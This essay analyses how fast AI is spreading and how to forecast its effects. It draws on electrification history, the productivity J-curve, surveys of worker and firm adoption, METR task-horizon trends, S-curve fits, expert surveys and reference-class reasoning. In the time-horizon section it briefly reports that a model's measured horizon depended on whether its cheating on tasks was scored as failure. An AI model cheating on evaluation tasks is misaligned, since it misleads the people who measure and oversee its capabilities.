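People have taken up AI faster than they took up electricity, the personal computer or the internet, so past lags are a poor guide to how soon people will start using it. They may be a better guide to how soon AI will raise productivity. Most of the delay with electricity came after factories could buy it, while they worked out how to reorganise around it. Most companies report little gain from AI so far.

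### Why electric factories took so long

Steam, electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, meaning that people use them across most of the economy and build further inventions on them. In 1990 the Stanford economist Paul David used the dynamo, which generates electric current, to explain why such technologies take so long to raise productivity. Factories had electric motors by the 1880s, but in 1899 motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article about David's work. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

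For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Manufacturers often just added electric motors to this system, each turning one section of shafting. The big gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts to support, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could place machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the rest. But all this required a new factory, and it rarely paid to scrap an old one that still worked. Grid power was also expensive until utilities cut their rates after 1914.

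Electricity probably gets too much credit for the productivity surge of the 1920s. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and worked harder to keep them. David and Wright attribute the surge to electrification and this change in the labor market, two largely separate developments that happened to coincide. The length of the delay between the arrival of electric power and the surge was partly an accident of timing, so forecasters shouldn't treat it as a property of electricity, much less assume that AI will take as long.

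### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning factories is an example of spending that official statistics mostly miss. Companies that adopt a new technology have to train staff, rewrite procedures and develop new products, and national accounts rarely count this work as investment. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) model how this omission distorts measured productivity. It looks too low while companies are doing the work and too high when the work pays off, producing a J-shaped curve.

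In an invented example, a company has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. It adopts a new technology and takes some workers off production to redesign the work. The redesign raises output per worker by 10% in year 3 and by 20% in year 4. The last column counts the redesign work at the value of the goods those workers would otherwise have made.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Goods made | Goods plus redesign work |
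|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 104.5 | 110 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Productivity rises by 20% over four years without ever falling, but a statistician who counts only goods sees it fall by 10% in the first two years and then rise by a third in the next two.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the model to American data and found a large effect for software and a smaller one for computer hardware. Their corrected level of productivity was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, which implies that official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year in between. The effect of AI was small but growing when the data ended, five years before ChatGPT was released.

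The productivity J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI after a few years of weak productivity figures. But people can also use it to explain away any weak figure, since a technology that will soon raise productivity and one that never will look the same during the dip. To tell them apart, researchers would have to show that companies are spending heavily on reorganisation.

### First use and heavy use

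*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach each of 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted them 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, covered 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found an average lag of 41 years.

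The average adoption lag of 45 years is a poor guide to ChatGPT's spread. It implies that ChatGPT, released in 2022, would reach the average country in 2067, yet ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in less than three years. The average mixes rich countries with poor ones that got the steam engine or the telephone very late, and it depends on the starting date chosen. Counting from 1956, when researchers founded the field, AI took 66 years to reach the general public, which is slower than average.

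How long a technology takes to reach a country is also different from how much people there use it afterwards. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates the two, using 25 technologies in 139 countries. Adoption curves have roughly the same shape everywhere, but a country's curve can be shifted right because the technology arrived late, or down because people use it less. In the intellectual property organisation's data, developing economies used technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

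Heavy use also follows a different path over time. The share of people who have used a technology can't go above 100%, so it has to level off, producing the familiar S-curve. But the amount of electricity each person uses can grow for a century. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the S-curve no longer fitted once they counted how intensively people used technologies. They also found that countries' levels of use had converged about three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

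This means the share of people using AI will soon grow more slowly, because most people will already be using it. Commentators will probably call that a stall, but it would be little evidence of whether those people are using AI for more of their work.

### How many people use AI?

Bick, Blandin and Deming began the best long-running survey of generative AI use in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), and have repeated it since. They copied questions that the American government began asking about computers in 1984, so that researchers can compare the answers. Between August 2024 and May 2026, the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI rose from 45% to 62%, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The share of workers who use it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%.

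*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) shows that the share of workers using generative AI at work fell slightly at the end of 2024 and has risen by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points every quarter since. Extending the trend since late 2024 in a straight line gives a forecast of about 50% at the end of 2026. Any theory of how AI spreads should have to forecast adoption more accurately than this.

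Most of this use is light. Nearly 90% of users use generative AI weekly, but only a quarter use it daily, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026). At least a fifth of workers use it in more than 80% of occupations, but fewer than 3% of individual tasks are done with AI by most of the people who do them. Equitable Growth describes adoption as "widespread but shallow".

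The wording of a survey question can change the answer a lot. A Gallup poll summarised in WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026) found that half of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 13% used it daily. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. A survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, also listed by the Stanford lab, found that use at work has recently gone down.

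### How many firms use AI?

Estimates for firms differ even more. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) provides two of the table's figures, collected from the consulting firm McKinsey and the payments company Ramp. Another comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

| Who was asked or observed | What counts as use | Share |
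|---|---|---|
| American employers of all sizes (Census Bureau) | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6%, early October 2026 |
| American employers with 250 or more staff (Census Bureau) | The same | 40.7%, average of six surveys to October 2026 |
| American businesses that use Ramp | Paid for an AI product that month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| Firms in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | Executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69%, published early 2026 |
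| Organisations in 97 countries (McKinsey) | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90%, mid-2026 |

The Census Bureau runs the most representative survey of American firms, but it has changed its AI question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which excluded uses such as a marketing department writing emails. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to the wording. On October 19, 2026, after an executive order, the bureau started asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). In December, IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026)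 reported that more firms were answering that they didn't know.

The Census figures from November 2025 to early October 2026, between the two changes in wording, are comparable with each other. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% over that period, according to bureau data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Small movements in the series can mislead forecasters. In September 2025 an investment firm published a chart from the same survey that appeared to show large companies giving up on AI, and a year earlier The Economist had seen a decline among all firms, but neither dip lasted.

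*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025. That figure is low partly because small firms dominate the count, with 95% of American firms having fewer than 50 employees. Weighting firms by employment raises it to 32%, but a Federal Reserve estimate that was also weighted by employment came to 78%, according to TechInformed. The remaining gap must come from what the surveys ask and who answers. An executive who has seen a colleague use a chatbot may well say that the firm uses AI, while the person filling in the Census form may not think that counts.

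Firms have been fairly good at forecasting their own adoption a few months ahead. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that. Around the end of 2025, firms expected a rate of 22% by the middle of 2026. By the U.S. Census Bureau's count, the rate was still between 17% and 20% up to May and passed 22% by early October, so the forecast was right about the direction but perhaps a few months early.

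### AI, the PC and the internet at the same age

To compare technologies fairly, Bick and colleagues counted years from each one's first mass-market product. They chose the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022. They have revised their AI figures for 2024 upwards since their first paper, so the table gives both versions where they differ.

| Technology | Years since launch | Any use | Use at work | Use outside work |
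|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 2 | 20% | – | – |
| PC | 3 | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Generative AI | 2 | 40–45% | 27–32% | 34% |
| Generative AI | 3.5 | 62% | 45% | – |
| Internet | 7 | 60% | – | – |
| PC | 22 | 70% | – | – |

AI reached about 60% of adults in half the time the internet took. At work, its lead over the PC was small at first. The 2025 draft of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* described AI as level with the PC, and the published version calls it faster. The lead has since widened. Government surveys found that about 47% of workers used a computer on the job in 1993, 12 years after the IBM PC came out, and AI had almost reached that level after three and a half years.

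How fast a technology seems to spread depends partly on the launch date chosen. Three popular home computers came out in 1977, and counting from then would make PC adoption look slower. Price matters more, because a PC was a large purchase and the internet needed a modem and a subscription, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. People will try something free even if it is of little use to them, so equal rates of adoption don't mean equal benefits.

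Electric motors supplied 5% of factory power in 1899, but the share of factories that owned one was much higher. The closest equivalent to the power figure for AI is the share of working hours in which people use it, which Bick and colleagues put at between 1% and 7% in late 2024. By that measure AI was roughly where electric motors were in 1899, although its share need not reach half before productivity rises.

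If AI repeated the delays of earlier technologies, its productivity gains would still be some way off. American productivity growth picked up around 1995, 14 years after the IBM PC and 24 after the microprocessor. Factories first used electric motors around 1884 (Devine 1983), about 35 years before the productivity surge of the 1920s began. Adding these delays to ChatGPT's release in 2022 gives 2036, 2046 and 2057. That is a wide range from only two technologies, computing and electricity, and the choice between the first two dates depends on whether a chatbot is more like a PC or a microprocessor.

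### Productivity and jobs so far

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but for only about an hour and a half a week on average.

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% said AI had raised employment, 2.0% said it had lowered it and 95.7% reported no change, and that the answers were similar two years earlier. If their answers are accurate, AI did not cause large job losses within the firms that replied. The survey can't show whether a firm would have hired more people without AI, or whether it took business from a competitor that then cut staff.

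In late 2024, the time workers reported saving with AI came to 1.4% of all working hours, which Bick and colleagues converted into a possible productivity gain of 1.1%. The estimate relies on workers' guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI, and it assumes that they used the saved time to produce more.

Executives expect AI to do more over the next three years, raising productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Even if the executives are right, AI would raise productivity by only about half a percent a year. American manufacturers achieved 5% a year in the 1920s, though not all of that came from electricity.

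### Do organisations set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument for a slow spread in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they put it in the same class as electricity and the internet. Their argument depends on separating four steps that people often run together:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as a better language model.
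2. Companies turn it into products that do something useful.
3. People and firms start using the products.
4. Organisations change their structure, rules and skills to get the full benefit.

Fast progress in the first step doesn't speed up the last one much, because people and institutions change at their own speed. Where mistakes are costly, even the second step is slow, because developers can learn how a product fails only by trying it in real conditions, carefully and on a small scale. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of a tool that American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in practice. They therefore expected AI to take decades to transform the economy. They also argued that the quick spread of chatbots is weaker evidence than it seems, because people use them for so few hours.

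AI became far more capable in the year and a half before Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject, with Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They now call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the idea that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. But they still think the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can check and its performance on open-ended ones. That would matter a lot for adoption, because much of the work in an ordinary company is hard to check.

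The adoption data mostly support those who expect AI to spread gradually. Models improved greatly between early 2025 and mid-2026, yet use at work rose by a steady two or three percentage points each quarter. Rules and the harm errors can cause also slow adoption. Equitable Growth reports that only 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI, although measures of what AI can do predicted 61%. Privacy rules are a likely reason.

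But the same research shows that organisations aren't the only thing slowing adoption. Among people doing similar tasks, some use AI for far more of them than others, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Experience explains more of it, as workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. If individual learning is the main obstacle, workers will use AI for more tasks as they gain experience, even if their companies don't reorganise, and this could happen faster than the history of the dynamo suggests.

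### Reasons AI might spread faster

People who expect a shorter delay argue that AI arrives over networks that already exist. Factories had to wait for cheap power from the grid, while anyone with an internet connection can use a new model on the day it comes out. Data on first use already confirm this. But manufacturers who had cheap power still needed new factories before the dynamo paid off, so easy access doesn't rule out a long delay. The share of working hours in which people use AI should show which obstacle matters more. If it's access, the share should climb quickly from the 1–7% of 2024, and if it's reorganisation, the share should lag well behind the number of users.

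Unlike the dynamo, AI may help to install itself. AI agents can connect software systems, write procedures and train staff, which are the hidden costs in the J-curve. If these get cheaper, the dip should be shallower and shorter. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning firms to set up an AI system with either agents or consultants, then comparing the cost and the number of months before staff use it routinely. Without a trial, they could check whether firms that adopt AI now spread it through their departments faster than early adopters did. At the end of 2025, 57% of the adopters in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* used AI in three business functions or fewer. Faster spread wouldn't by itself prove that AI was responsible, though, because later firms can also copy earlier ones.

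Another reply is that AI may change AI research before it changes much else. The leading laboratories employ few people, have no old factories to protect and already use AI to write most of their code. Their progress could speed up while the average firm is still deciding whether to buy AI tools, and none of the surveys above would show it. Such a speed-up is compatible with slow diffusion, and Kapoor and his co-authors allow for it. They dispute whether much more capable systems would then overcome the slowness of organisations. Evidence from past technologies can't settle that, because none of them could reorganise a firm themselves.

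Comparing new firms with old ones could show whether organisations are the bottleneck. In the 1920s the gains from electrification came largely from new factories, which had no old layout to work around. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more. If productivity starts to rise at young firms while similar older ones stay flat, the older ones are probably held back by not having reorganised. If both stay flat for years while using AI heavily, the technology itself is probably the problem. If both rise, Narayanan and Kapoor were too pessimistic about how fast organisations can change. The executives' forecasts can be checked sooner, since they run to about early 2029. The simplest rival forecast is that the next three years will be like the last three, with no visible effect at nine firms in ten.

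## How much should these records change an AI forecast?

Past booms should raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of an AI crash, but they should move a forecast of AI's capabilities by only a few percentage points, or by a year or two. Extrapolating trends has done better in tests than any of the cycle models, although its errors become large within a decade. Forecasters of advanced AI disagree by decades, so the delay a crash might cause is small by comparison.

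### How accurate is trend extrapolation?

The simplest alternative to a cycle model is to assume that a technology will keep improving at its recent rate. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six rules of this kind on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using hindcasts from many starting years.

Two rules predicted costs about equally well. Under Wright's law, which dates from 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but the two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows at a steady rate. If production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, both rules forecast a 20% fall every two years. *How well do experience curves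 predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that the two laws' forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

A third rule, which combined the two laws, was flexible enough to fit past data well, but that flexibility also made its forecasts so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Gartner's and Perez's models may have the same problem because they allow many exceptions.

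Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity for homes would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a typical error of about a factor of five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why errors grow like this. They assumed that each year's change in the logarithm of cost is a constant trend plus a random shock, and that shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the average squared error is

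K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ in the last bracket comes from the shocks, and τ²/m comes from not knowing the true trend. The two are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data look back. Beyond that, most of the error comes from having the wrong trend. For a technology as erratic as solar panels (K = 0.15), the formula gives these typical errors:

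| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.3 | Factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | Factor of 2.0 | Factor of 1.5 |
| 10 | Factor of 3.2 | Factor of 1.9 |
| 20 | Factor of 8.3 | Factor of 2.9 |

Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each using six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. Squared errors were about twice what the formula gives, because good years tend to follow good years. That would raise the ten-year error in the middle column from a factor of 3.2 to about 5. Once they allowed for the link between years, the model described the errors well at nearly every forecast length. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

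Farmer and Lafond, however, started their test with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that weren't clearly getting cheaper, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. Their results therefore show how well a trend predicts a technology that is known to be improving, but not how often a promising technology fails to improve at all.

Trend-based forecasts can also be too cautious. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a comparison of expert forecasts and trend models for six energy technologies. Both tended to predict that costs would fall more slowly than they did.

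No cycle model has been tested with anything like 6,391 hindcasts, and the surge and Kondratiev wave models never could be, because there are too few surges and waves. The closest equivalent for the hype cycle is Dedehayir and Steinert's study, in which technologies moved along the curve far more slowly than Gartner's timings imply.

Trend extrapolation has one famous success in AI. In their 1995 AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) call this an exception in *Forecasting AI Progress*, since most earlier forecasts of AI did badly. They suggest that chess was easier to forecast because it had an accepted rating scale, while most forecasters were trying to predict when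 something as vague as "machine intelligence" would arrive.

### The length of tasks AI can finish

The closest thing to a chess rating for today's AI comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its researchers collect tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pay skilled people to do them. They then give each task to an AI model six times and fit a curve of its success rate against the time people needed. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. A five-hour horizon means the model has an even chance of succeeding at tasks that take a person five hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

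METR reported in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements using longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the newest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

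A small hindcast shows how well simple rules would have done. In late 2025 the leading model on METR's list was Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. The table shows the results of applying three rules to that figure, alongside a published forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours.

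| Forecast | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|
| No change | 5 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 16 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 40 hours |
| Cotra's median | 24 hours |
| **Reported in November 2026** | **About 40 hours** |

The seven-month rule's forecast was too low by a factor of 2.4, but its squared error on a log scale was still about 80% smaller than that of a forecast of no change. The four-month rule was almost exactly right, but at the start of the year nobody knew which rule to use. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she raised her estimate only a little for the recent pace, which looked faster than the long-run trend, but not clearly so. By early March, a newer model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative.

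The length of the time horizon is far less certain than its growth rate. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A month later, METR (2026) reported a horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that gap equals about 16 months of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

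Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Some of the earlier growth in horizons was therefore easier than it looked, but that doesn't apply to the growth from five hours to forty.

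The bigger doubt is whether these tasks resemble ordinary work. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. METR's researchers also asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In OpenAI's November report on its own research, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, agents finished about 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, not a week.

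In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses this report to argue that forecasters have been misled. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmarks imply task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in practice. The comparison is rough because Naam had to convert general benchmark scores into task lengths, and some of the tasks OpenAI's staff gave to AI may have been impossible for anyone. If both measures doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put performance on real work about 18 months behind the benchmarks. Naam says the gap is widening, which would make the lag longer.

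Extending METR's trend far ahead is also risky because the trend is faster than any on which anyone has tested extrapolation. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth each year. DNA sequencing, the fastest improver among Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, got about 2.3 times cheaper each year, and they found that faster improvers were also more erratic. Starting from a working week in November 2026, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours by mid-2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and by early 2030 if it went back to doubling every seven months.

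### S-curves that predicted a slowdown

An exponential trend can't continue forever, so some researchers fit S-curves to AI progress instead. But the first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so a small change in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. METR rejects S-curve fits for this reason.

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, added together three overlapping S-curves, one for each wave of AI since 1950. They concluded that the present wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade between 2035 and 2040 without a fundamental breakthrough. They also concluded that a "singularity", in which AI improves itself explosively, was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

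The paper counted well-known AI systems and, as a check, AI papers on a preprint server. Neither count measures capability, and a year with a few very strong models could add less than a year with many weak ones. The dates for the earlier waves also look odd. In the fitted curve, the second wave grew fastest in 1993, the last year of the AI winter in the usual chronology. A formula for modelling financial bubbles fitted the total almost as closely as the S-curves did, so their good fit doesn't show that AI follows S-curves.

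The paper's slowdown dates can't be tested yet, even by its own measure, the yearly number of new systems. Its published parameters imply that this number will be about 8% below its peak at the end of 2026, 32% below at the start of 2030 and 90% below at the start of 2040. An 8% drop would be too small to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation. Capability growth clearly didn't peak in 2024, since METR's time horizon has grown faster in 2026 than it has on average since 2019.

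*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's measurements. It put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow and the curve is halfway to its ceiling, at June 6, 2025. GPT-5, released two months after that date, had a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, so a curve that fitted the data well could hardly have had a ceiling above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already exceeded that when the paper came out, and a model released the same month reached about 12 hours.

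Their curve failed so quickly partly because they minimised errors in hours instead of percentages, which let the few longest horizons dominate the result, and because they judged the curve by its fit to the same data they had fitted it to. They didn't present it as a rigorous forecast, and said that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

Their second, more interesting model multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for its ability to reason step by step, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential until the last one levels off. On this account, growth continues only if researchers keep finding new sources of improvement, which is reasonable and a milder version of the idea behind Perez's surges. But by November 2026, more than five months after the second inflection point,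 METR had still found no slowdown. A forecaster who expects each S-curve to level off also has to predict whether another will start, and the fitted curves contain no information about that.

### What experts and superforecasters expect

Surveys of people can include evidence that no single trend does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence. Under its demanding definition, AI had to outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of their tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

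The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047. News reports often leave out the condition that the panel agrees. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put the 50% date in the late 2050s.

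These groups have recently underestimated AI progress. Posts by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) show that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. On this question alone, their Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. In the 2026 survey, both groups expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. METR had already measured one at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

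Two underestimates of benchmark scores don't prove that 2050 is too late a date for AI to beat professionals in every office occupation. Doing so depends much more on judgment than passing a mathematics test does, and many past forecasts of AI replacing whole jobs set the date too early.

### Priors from reference classes

Another approach starts from how often people have achieved similar goals. In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked what someone should believe who knew when AI research began and that it hadn't yet succeeded, but nothing about how capable AI had become. He treated each year since 1956 as an attempt to build artificial general intelligence. If the chance of success in the first year was p, the chance in the next year after n failures is

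1 ÷ (1/p + n)

When p is one half, this is Laplace's rule of succession. Davidson considered one half far too high for a hard research goal. He chose about 1 in 300 after looking at technologies that serious research fields had tried to build, inventions that transformed work, and how long mathematicians took to settle well-known conjectures.

By the end of 2020 there had been 65 failures, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1 in 365, and the chance of success between 2021 and 2036 was about 4%. Davidson raised this to 8% because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power had grown quickly, so a year of research in 2021 counted as more attempts than a year in 1960. His range was 1% to 18%, and almost all of that spread comes from the choice of reference classes and the definition of an attempt.

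He expected people to update this starting point with evidence about AI itself. There is a great deal of such evidence by 2026, and it should now count for much more than the starting point.

### The reference-class problem

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn imagined that nine in ten Englishmen who lived in Madeira became ill, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis who lived there got better. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so it is unclear from the figures whether he should go. Every case belongs to many classes, and each can have a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

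AI fits into at least five classes:

| Class | Cases | Usual outcome | Implication for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving technologies | 53 | Costs keep falling at roughly the recent rate | Steady improvement |
| General-purpose technologies | About 3 | Productivity rises decades after first use | Large productivity gains some time from the 2030s to the 2050s |
| Investment booms | About 200 | Three in four end in a bust | A crash is likely |
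| Past AI booms | 1 to 3 | Funding falls | A 50–80% chance of a bust |
| Growth revolutions (farming and industry) | 2 | World economic growth speeds up many times over | Growth far faster than today's |

Part of the disagreement between reference classes disappears when the question is specific. Investment booms are a sensible class for forecasting share prices, and general-purpose technologies for forecasting productivity. Both can be right, as they were with railways and electricity. The classes conflict when they are used to forecast the same thing. For the pace of technical progress over the next ten years, improving technologies suggest that it will stay about the same, past AI booms suggest a stall, and growth revolutions suggest a sharp acceleration.

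The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. His advice helps only a little here, because the narrowest class that includes the present AI boom has no other members. Three tests are more useful for choosing between classes.

The members of a reference class should share the cause of the outcome being forecast. Past investment booms are a fairly good reference class for forecasting a crash, because borrowed money, excited buyers and uncertain profits produce crashes whatever the technology. Past AI booms are a weaker one, because government grants paid for much of the earlier research, while companies and their investors pay for most of it now.

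The record should also contain enough cases. Two growth revolutions, thousands of years apart, can show that such a change is possible, but they can't give a useful yearly probability.

Finally, a record should include cases regardless of how they turned out. All five classes do badly on this criterion. Historians remember revolutions because they succeeded and manias because they failed, and Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies exclude those that didn't improve. The best available lists, such as Goldfarb and Kirsch's, start from innovations and then check which ones had bubbles.

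Even with these tests, people often choose the reference class after choosing the conclusion. An investor who wants to sell can cite railways, and a company that wants to raise money can cite electricity. This is a strong objection because both comparisons can be honest and accurate. Readers of such a forecast should ask which other classes the forecaster tried and what they implied. A forecaster can reduce the temptation by choosing the class before looking up its base rate and publishing the results for every plausible class.

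Testing the reference classes on an earlier date also helps. In 2016, a forecaster who used past AI booms would have expected a bust like the one Hanson predicted, while one who extended trends in computing power and performance would have expected continued improvement. The second forecaster would have done much better over the next ten years, but this is one comparison over one decade, and the trend could still break.

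### Update one: AI is "in the trough"

Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster updates a forecast on a piece of news by multiplying the prior odds of the event by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the news if the event is going to happen, divided by its probability if the event isn't.

Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2039, roughly what the survey of experts implies. That is odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. Gartner then announces that AI is in the trough of disillusionment. The probabilities in the first two columns are assumptions, since nobody has measured them.

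| Chance of the label if AGI comes by 2039 | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 20% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 17% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 14% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 6% |

The first two rows are the most realistic. Gartner's label mostly reflects companies' disappointment with their early results, which would be common whether AI was three years or thirty from matching professionals. The last row would be justified only if companies were rarely disappointed by a technology that is about to become far more capable, and the history of the internet is evidence against that.

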